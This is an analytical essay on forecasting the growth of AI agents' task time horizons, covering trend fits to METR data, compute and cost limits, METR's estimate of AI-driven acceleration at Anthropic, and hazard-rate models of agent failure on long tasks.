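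Ge and colleagues argue that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

They then built a second model, to explain why growth might look exponential without being so. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two parts, the ability of the underlying language model and a boost from reasoning:

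h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning part boosts only models trained to reason. In the fitted version, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as gains from older methods were slowing, and it kept the total rising. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several such sigmoids eventually flattens, so exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

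They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons. The last column shows its square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve in Ge and colleagues | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
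| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues themselves say that the comparison, which the single sigmoid appears to win easily, is not fair. They fitted the single sigmoid by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold miss on GPT-2's two seconds adds less than 0.1. The sigmoid is therefore fitted mostly to the last few models, and METR's line to all of them. The comparison also uses the same data that the curves were fitted to, and the two-part models have more parameters to adjust.

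The bottom row of the table shows why the ranking is weak evidence about the shape of growth. The two-part exponential model becomes METR's exponential if the reasoning boost is zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

Later models are a better test, and their results fit neither sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The single sigmoid's inflection point is in June 2025, when the leading horizon was about two hours, so it should level off at around four hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and even the lower end of its interval is 5 hours.

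The two-part model held up a little longer. Its projections roughly match those of METR's exponential until July 2026, when the seven-month trend, continued from GPT-5, reaches about 7 hours. After that, each part can at most double, so the model's plateau can't be much above 28 hours. By Faisal's account, GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September was about a working week, which exceeds that limit. METR's original exponential was also too low, since it implied only about 4 hours for February.

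So the evidence counts against a ceiling of a few hours, and probably against one of a day or so, but it cannot exclude a ceiling of several hundred hours. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and never claimed to have a rigorous forecast of their own. The errors that followed support their point about fragility, though in the opposite direction from the one they feared.

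### Growth that speeds up

Superexponential growth means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Some forecasters expect this because of how long tasks differ from short ones, but they can also look for it in the data. METR's early comparison favoured a plain exponential over the hyperbola. Since then, estimates of the doubling time have fallen from about seven months for the whole period to around four months for recent years, which is the pattern superexponential growth would produce.

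A single change of pace in 2024 would produce the same pattern. Both explanations fit the past, and their forecasts diverge only slowly. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to a work-month in 12 months, compared with 14 on a plain exponential, where every doubling takes four months. Progress between releases is so uneven that a two-month difference would be hard to detect. Reaching a 2,000-hour work-year would take 21 months on the superexponential curve and 28 on the plain exponential. The superexponential curve can't hold indefinitely, because the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, but it could still be accurate for the next year or two.

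### From 16 hours to a work-month

For forecasts of the next few years, the trend's starting year matters more than any of this. A straight line fitted to all the data since 2019 averages the slow early growth with the faster growth after 2024. A line fitted only to recent models avoids that, but it rests on fewer points, and these include the horizons that METR measures least precisely. If the estimate for the newest horizon were twice the true value, a two-year trend with a four-month doubling time would appear to double every 3.4 months. The same error at the end of a seven-year trend would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about six and a half months.

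Going from 16 hours to 167 is a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. The time this takes depends on which doubling time the forecaster believes:

| Doubling time | Models it describes | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024, in METR's January 2026 estimate | 10 months |
| 4 months | Since 2023, approximately | 14 months |
| 7 months | Since 2019, in METR's 2025 study | 24 months |

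All three rows use the same kind of curve and data from the same organisation. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, faced this choice in January 2026 when she forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She couldn't tell whether the recent pace was really faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, that forecast already felt much too conservative to her.

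Malo and colleagues fitted trends starting in 2019 and 2023 to METR's newer data, leaving out the unreliable horizons above 16 hours. For models since 2023, they found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. That trend reaches a work-month around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend from 2019 reaches it in November 2028, well outside that range. The range reflects only uncertainty from which models are in the sample. It doesn't account for whether METR's tasks are representative or whether 2023 is the right place to start. At an 80% success rate, the dates move to September 2028 for the 2023 trend and August 2030 for the 2019 trend.

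The faster of these two lines reaches a 40-hour working week in December 2026, and the slower one in November 2027. If Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, a model reached that level in September 2026, three months ahead of the faster line and more than a year ahead of the slower one. A single estimate without an uncertainty interval can't show whether growth is still speeding up, but it makes the seven-month doubling time hard to defend as a description of current growth.

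## What could make the rate of progress change?

A doubling time describes past growth without explaining it. The time horizons METR measured grew as they did because AI companies kept spending more on computing power, hired more researchers and found better training methods. Extending the trend assumes that all of this will continue at the same pace.

Economists have distrusted such assumptions since *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in which Robert Lucas argued that relations fitted to past data reflect the decisions people made under the policies of the time, so they can fail when the policy changes. The standard example is the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but this depended partly on people not expecting the inflation. Once inflation stayed high,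 firms and workers came to expect it and built it into prices and wages, and unemployment rose anyway. Lucas accepted that a fitted model could still forecast well in the short term, but he objected to using it after the process behind it had changed.

Economists call such a change a structural break. Gregory Chow's 1960 test fits one line to the whole period and separate lines before and after a chosen date, then checks whether the separate lines improve the fit by more than chance would explain. It assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Donald Andrews (1993) derived a stricter standard for analysts who search for the best date, since almost any noisy series seems to bend somewhere. The same problem caused Ho and colleagues' false alarms on simulated histories. Even when a break is real, forecasting after it is hard because the earlier data are misleading and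 there are few later data.

The growth rate of a total can also change when the growth rates of its parts don't. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, a chart of the best AI model from any company gets steeper if a faster-improving company overtakes the leader, even if neither company has changed pace.

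### Limits on compute, money, energy and data

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much a company gets out of each calculation. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, their product, "effective compute", grows twelvefold a year.

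With those illustrative numbers, compute accounts for 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every nine months. The real slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, includes this second effect. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies invest in compute for research. Because compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. With OpenAI's projections of its own computing power as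 input, the model gives one case in which the 80% horizon reaches a month about seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. However, the model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating research without more compute, so the projected delay isn't evidence against that possibility.

Money is the easiest limit to foresee. A company that triples its spending on compute every year goes from $1 billion to $1 trillion in a little over six years, and few could continue much beyond that. Growing revenue can postpone the limit by paying for more compute, as Todd points out, but revenue can't grow tenfold a year for long either.

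The physical limits seem to be further off. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how large a training run could be, given the supply of electricity, chips and data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concludes that a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production the tightest constraints. The estimate doesn't show that companies would find such a run worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

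Companies can also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

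Unlike a lasting shortage, a pause would delay progress without changing its rate afterward. If every company stopped all work for three months and then resumed at the old pace, each later milestone would arrive three months late. The delay would be shorter if researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause. A pause at one company might not show on a chart of the industry's best models. An agreement to go more slowly would reduce the rate of progress for as long as companies kept to it.

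### Speed-ups that run out

A new training method can raise the rate of progress for just a few years. Reasoning models, for example, depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly at first because they had been spending so little.

Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. The company could increase reinforcement learning compute twentyfold a year for two years, which would raise its share to 5% and then 25%. In the third year, even spending all training compute on reinforcement learning would allow only a sixteenfold increase. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than the total. A trend fitted to the first two years would therefore be too steep for later years.

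The post *METR Time Horizons*, a response to Time Horizon 1.1, expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending. Evidence from Anthropic in late 2026 suggests otherwise, though it covers only one company and 2027 is still to come.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI that helps with AI research could have a more lasting effect, because each improved model would help build the next. The most direct evidence comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, holding some fifteen interviews and reviewing data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests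 for data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Claude models rose before and after October 2025, and estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026.

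That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also varied the analysis, for example by changing its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR thought that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, but almost every version gave an estimate of around two, according to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Most of the team settled on a doubling, partly because of evidence they could not publish, though some disagreed.

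METR then looked for the cause, and was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase training compute faster. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". The timing is also consistent with AI contributing to the acceleration, which began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours.

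METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI would have added 80% of the old rate and other causes 20%. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% figure is a judgement that METR called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already objected to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and earlier research showing that people answer such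 questions badly.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's roughly 100-page report because of Anthropic's redactions. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Publishing the details might not have settled the matter because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

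METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These facts matter more than usual when readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

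Forecasters who rely on public information may also learn of a change late. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, where Anthropic conceded that the factor might plausibly exceed two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two, measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

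### Was Anthropic catching up?

One company can speed up without AI progress as a whole speeding up. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that each of the two leading companies has sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's rate did not double that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had brought a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it isn't. So Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which benefited OpenAI a year earlier.

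METR's own analysis partly supports this. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier rate was unusually low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The timing doesn't fit nostalgebraist's account well, though, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the bend. The company may have scaled up the training only later, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. For a forecaster, the two accounts differ most in what they imply about Anthropic's new rate, which should hold steady or fall if the cause was a training method that arrived late, but could keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research.

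In an objection reported by 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise to Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger training run. Such runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is now about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well. A jump raises every later score by the same amount but doesn't repeat every year, so over the next year METR's main estimate implies 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, dprkay's about 1.6 and Ord's about 1.4.

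Rising inputs could also explain some of the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also buy compute for experiments and hire staff. These inputs would have to grow faster than before, because the old trend already included steady growth. According to a German translation of its report in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant that other inputs would probably have to increase notably. 80,000 Hours argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not sustained it for a year. Without figures for staff and experiments, outsiders can't estimate how much these inputs contributed.

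The contributions of inputs and AI are hard to separate. AI agents run on compute, so a company that runs more of them is increasing an input as well as using better AI. A chip shortage would also slow an acceleration that depends on large numbers of agents, so the limits that Whitfill and colleagues studied are relevant here too.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers objections to the benchmark data by pointing out that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on that data. The benchmark data is the part of the evidence that was not redacted, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says he came away convinced. Neither reply establishes what caused the improvement, because Tadepalli checked only how fast Anthropic has improved, and METR's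 reasons for attributing most of the improvement to AI remain redacted.

Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. AI plausibly caused most of this speedup, but that is much less certain. METR says its own estimate might be too high, for example because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or too low, for example because AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real effects. In mathematics, for instance, 80,000 Hours notes that scores haven't risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

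### How strongly does better AI speed up research?

Cotra shows that researchers would have to work more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Suppose that compute and algorithms each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to bring the total to four, so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast. If algorithms originally contributed twice as much as compute, research on algorithms has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' study and did not see the unredacted report.

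Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Tripling the rate of progress on algorithms then takes nine times the labour. The table applies the same steps to other estimates of the acceleration, assuming that compute and algorithms started out equal and that AI caused all of the change.

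| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the higher pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten today, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support because METR had good reasons to distrust the polls, and because at an acceleration of 1.4 the required uplift would be only about a quarter of what the staff reported.

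The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour mattered less and experiments more, so that progress grew with labour to the power of 0.3, going 2.5 times as fast would take 21 times the labour. With a power of 0.7, it would take less than four times. In any such formula, faster researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments. In practice, as Brinsa observes, an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

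Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of effective compute makes the same research effort yield 30% less progress, then under the square-root rule, with experiment compute and staff unchanged, effective labour must double to keep up the pace. If the better AI more than doubles effective labour, progress keeps accelerating. With a smaller increase, progress slows, even though AI is helping more than before.

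A forecaster can't use a single measured acceleration to predict what will follow, because a one-time gain from AI assistance and the start of a runaway process can both double the pace for a year. To tell them apart, the forecaster needs to know how the gain from AI assistance changes from one model to the next and how fast returns diminish. Anthropic has data on both, but its published evidence is mostly informal polls.

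### Reasoning from causes instead of trends

If trends can break, a forecaster can instead start from their causes, an approach often called first-principles forecasting. Sevilla and colleagues did this for compute by starting with power stations, chip factories and stocks of data rather than past training runs. For capabilities, the forecaster must also consider whether companies can train AI on the work in question.

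Past automation is a poor guide to which tasks AI will master next. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, more than two decades before they could write a competent essay, although most people find writing an essay easier. Language models then learned to write because the internet held vast amounts of text to imitate, and they improved quickly at programming and mathematics partly because a program can check the answers. In each case, progress followed the available training material and feedback. A list of the tasks AI has already mastered doesn't show whether the next task has either.

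Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reliable way to score them. A software test can return a result in minutes, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts in a day. A company that wants to train a model to plan sales campaigns may have to wait three months for each result, and a change in the market could make a good plan look bad. Extra compute helps less with this task, because it can't make customers respond sooner. Simulated customers might provide useful feedback faster, but only if they behave enough like real ones. A trend in coding scores therefore would not show whether progress on sales planning and similar work will stay slow or suddenly speed up with a new source of feedback, even if coding keeps improving at its present speed.

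Reasoning from causes can also go wrong, because errors in the estimates multiply. A forecast that multiplies five independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of two, is uncertain by a factor of nearly five. Forecasters can also easily overlook a cause. METR examined whether algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, and found no significant bottleneck. But its view changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in the result. Forecasters outside the company have much less information.

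## Is long work only a longer chain of short tasks?

Anyone who extrapolates a time horizon from 16 hours to a work-month assumes that month-long work needs more of the abilities AI already has, and no new ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this kind of inference for decades as the "first-step fallacy", an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A person walking up a hill gets closer to the sky but can't reach it that way. Early success is likewise a first step only if the same approach can reach the goal.

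Epoch AI, for example, describes a calculation in which the researcher Tamay Besiroglu converted the ratings of chess programs into time horizons. On that scale, chess computers already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. The conversion is speculative, but a forecaster who trusted it would have wrongly expected machines to take over a lot of office work by then.

Dreyfus's objection doesn't specify the task length at which progress would stop, so a critic could have raised it at any point on METR's chart. The chart runs from two seconds to about a working week, which is 16 doublings, and a work-month is only two more. Anyone who expects the trend to break there needs a reason why week-long and month-long tasks should differ more than second-long and hour-long tasks did. But nearly all of those 16 doublings come from self-contained software tasks, so they are evidence only about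 that kind of work.

### A constant chance of failure

In the simplest account, a long task is a chain of short ones, and a mistake in any link ruins the whole. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early data fit this account quite well. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then halves with each further horizon length:

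P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Ord calls h a half-life because radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time, and a five-day week's work about 3% of the time.

To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t. The same step gives the 99% horizon:

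80% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h

99% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145h

So an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to ten minutes. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or six doublings behind it. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about four years after reaching 50%. At four months per doubling, the delay is about two years.

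The model needs one fitted number per agent, while METR's formula needs two. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes; METR measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. METR first reported a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the reported figure was 27. With a constant rate, Opus 4.5 would have succeeded on 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%, so it failed about three times as often as a constant rate would predict.

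Part of the discrepancy may come from the curve that METR fitted. When METR tried other curves, the largest corrections it found were a 35% cut to the 50% horizon and a doubling of the 80% horizon. If Opus 4.5 needed both, its predicted 80% horizon would be 60 minutes and its measured one 54, so one model can't settle whether the chance of failure is constant. But the 80% horizons in METR's original study were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and a constant chance of failure implies that they would be only three times shorter.

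### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a formula that lets this rate change:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, which gives the same formula as before, and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, most of them near 0.6, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

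| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A work-month is about ten times a 16-hour horizon. An agent with that horizon would complete one in a thousand month-long tasks according to the first column, and one in sixteen according to the second. METR's data can't show which estimate is closer, because no task in those suites was that long.

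A k of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord had expected the model's k to be closer to the human value. He was puzzled that it was about the same as other models' and suspected noise. The human value is doubtful too. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early, and a mix of stronger and weaker people would also flatten the curve.

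More importantly, none of this shows that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, so the risk never changes within a task. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, which means that 82% of the attempts that survive the first hour also survive the second. The survival rate rises because most attempts at hard tasks fail in the first hour, and nine in ten of the attempts that reach the second are at easy tasks.

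Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that the problem is general. When METR's curve has a slope below 1, as it does for most recent models, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task with the same hazard. The agent should then succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks about as often as it completes two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, two fresh starts are riskier than one long run, so the agent should succeed twice in a row only about as often as it completes tasks longer than two hours. In METR's newer data, the matching length was typically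 about 1.6 hours. None of the paper's main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard for any model, and the results for the five strongest models in the older data pointed to a rising hazard.

That second result is fragile. It disappears in the newer data when the analysis keeps only tasks that METR timed people doing. It also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, but the numbers would look the same if long tasks were harder per hour. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code.

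*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) avoided the problem by varying the length of generated tasks, over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, success fell by a steady percentage with each added step, as Ord first proposed. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length, after which their success rates collapsed. The paper compared only steady decay, a threshold and a straight line, so it could have missed a failure rate per step that changes slowly. The eight collapses are still a warning for forecasters, who could not have predicted them from an agent's near-perfect record on shorter tasks.

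### What a newcomer doesn't know

Even an accurate hazard model would apply only to tasks like those in the test. Kwa and colleagues made a small check on this, using issues in METR's own code that its staff had to fix anyway. They timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors on four issues. The maintainers needed five minutes for each of three issues and 20 minutes for the fourth. The contractors needed between 69 and 113 minutes, or 5 to 18 times as long.

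The AI agents' results matched the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes and a contractor took 93, while three AI models from 2024 did not complete it in about 30 attempts. METR's curve predicts such failures on a 93-minute task, but they would be very surprising on a five-minute task, because these models usually completed tasks of that length.

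The time a person takes on a task therefore partly reflects missing context, which is what experienced employees know but nobody has written into the task. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours in contractors' time might have a horizon of only 40 minutes to two and a half hours in maintainers' time. That 5- to 18-fold difference equals roughly two to four doublings, or about 9 to 17 months at the recent pace.

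But the factor may not apply to longer tasks. In all four cases the contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning their way around the code than a multiplier. On a 40-hour task, an extra hour and a half would hardly matter. However, a long project also takes more knowledge of the organisation than a quick fix, and new programmers often need weeks before they are of much use. Four small issues, one of which the contractor didn't fix well enough for METR to accept, aren't enough to show how the extra time grows with the length of the task.

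*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have drawn a harsher conclusion from this test. It says METR compares AI with the wrong people, because most programmers know their code well. METR chose tasks that need little context partly so that contractors could do them fairly, but the critique objects that this removes the part of the job where people have an advantage. METR's reason for choosing a month-long horizon strengthens the objection. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees begin to cover their cost after about that long, so an AI system with that horizon could perhaps pick up context as new employees do. But if the month-long tasks in the test need little context, a model could pass them without showing that it can pick up context.

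Missing context also stops AI from taking over tasks that are much shorter. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and language models write good ones. But when Epoch AI went through a researcher's inbox, it found that the difficulty was missing information. Answering a message about a job required knowing whether he wanted it and when he was free, and following up on a conversation required knowing what the two people had said. Access to a calendar would provide some of this information, but recording everybody's conversations raises problems that a better model won't fix.

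Long work also depends more than short tasks do on noticing one's own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning a task too soon, sometimes by submitting an answer without checking it. These are old models, and agents that now complete 12-hour tasks must recover from mistakes much better. But a programming error usually produces an error message within seconds, whereas a wrong assumption about what customers want may go unnoticed for months, and by then much of the later work depends on it.

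The chain model also assumes that someone has already specified the tasks. Benchmark instructions set the goal, but in a research project the result of one experiment determines whether the next is worth running, and a good researcher will sometimes drop the original question. The closest evidence on this is METR's failure to get a useful evaluation design from AI models. Choosing goals may be a separate skill from reaching them, and a longer horizon on assigned tasks is weak evidence that a model can choose goals well.

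### Dividing the work and repairing mistakes

Companies divide month-long projects into parts and check the work along the way. Suppose an agent completes half of all 16-hour tasks, and a company splits a 160-hour project into ten of them. If the agent must get all ten right in one pass, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If someone checks each part and sends back the failures, the agent needs about two attempts per part, or 20 in total, to finish the project.

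This calculation is too optimistic because retrying doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails. If a third of tasks are like this, as they were for GPT-5 near its horizon, a ten-part project has less than a 2% chance of containing none of them, and people would have to do about three parts themselves. The company might still save a lot of labour. Being able to divide up long projects is therefore a better reason to expect AI to speed them up than to expect AI to do them alone.

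Somebody also has to decide where to divide the work, describe each part and make sure that the parts fit together. Epoch AI takes the argument to its limit, where it implies that an AI system that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, since all work consists of one-second actions. But each of those actions depends on context from thousands of others, and when the result is bad, nobody can tell which action caused it. METR doesn't count a batch of separate short problems as one long task, so it would call work month-long only if it doesn't divide cleanly. By that standard, much of what an employee does in a month is not long work.

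Better error correction could lengthen horizons even if agents made just as many mistakes. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of its steps and never recovers has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it has the same chance of getting through 693 steps. If it repairs 99%, the number is about 6,900. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% thus makes the horizon ten times as long, enough to go from 16 hours to a work-month.

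An agent can't repair mistakes it doesn't notice. If it never notices 2% of its errors, perhaps because it misunderstood the purpose of the work, then even perfect repair of the rest leaves it at about 3,500 steps. A benchmark whose tasks rarely involve such errors would not show this limit. People could raise the limit by checking the agent's work, but that would take their time.

### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

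Error correction is one reason to think each doubling could come sooner than the last. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues more broadly that later doublings require fewer new skills. To go from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks, a programmer must learn to plan, test and keep track of what is done. But someone who can run a two-month project can usually run a four-month one. On this view, task length should matter little once AI has the general skills for long work.

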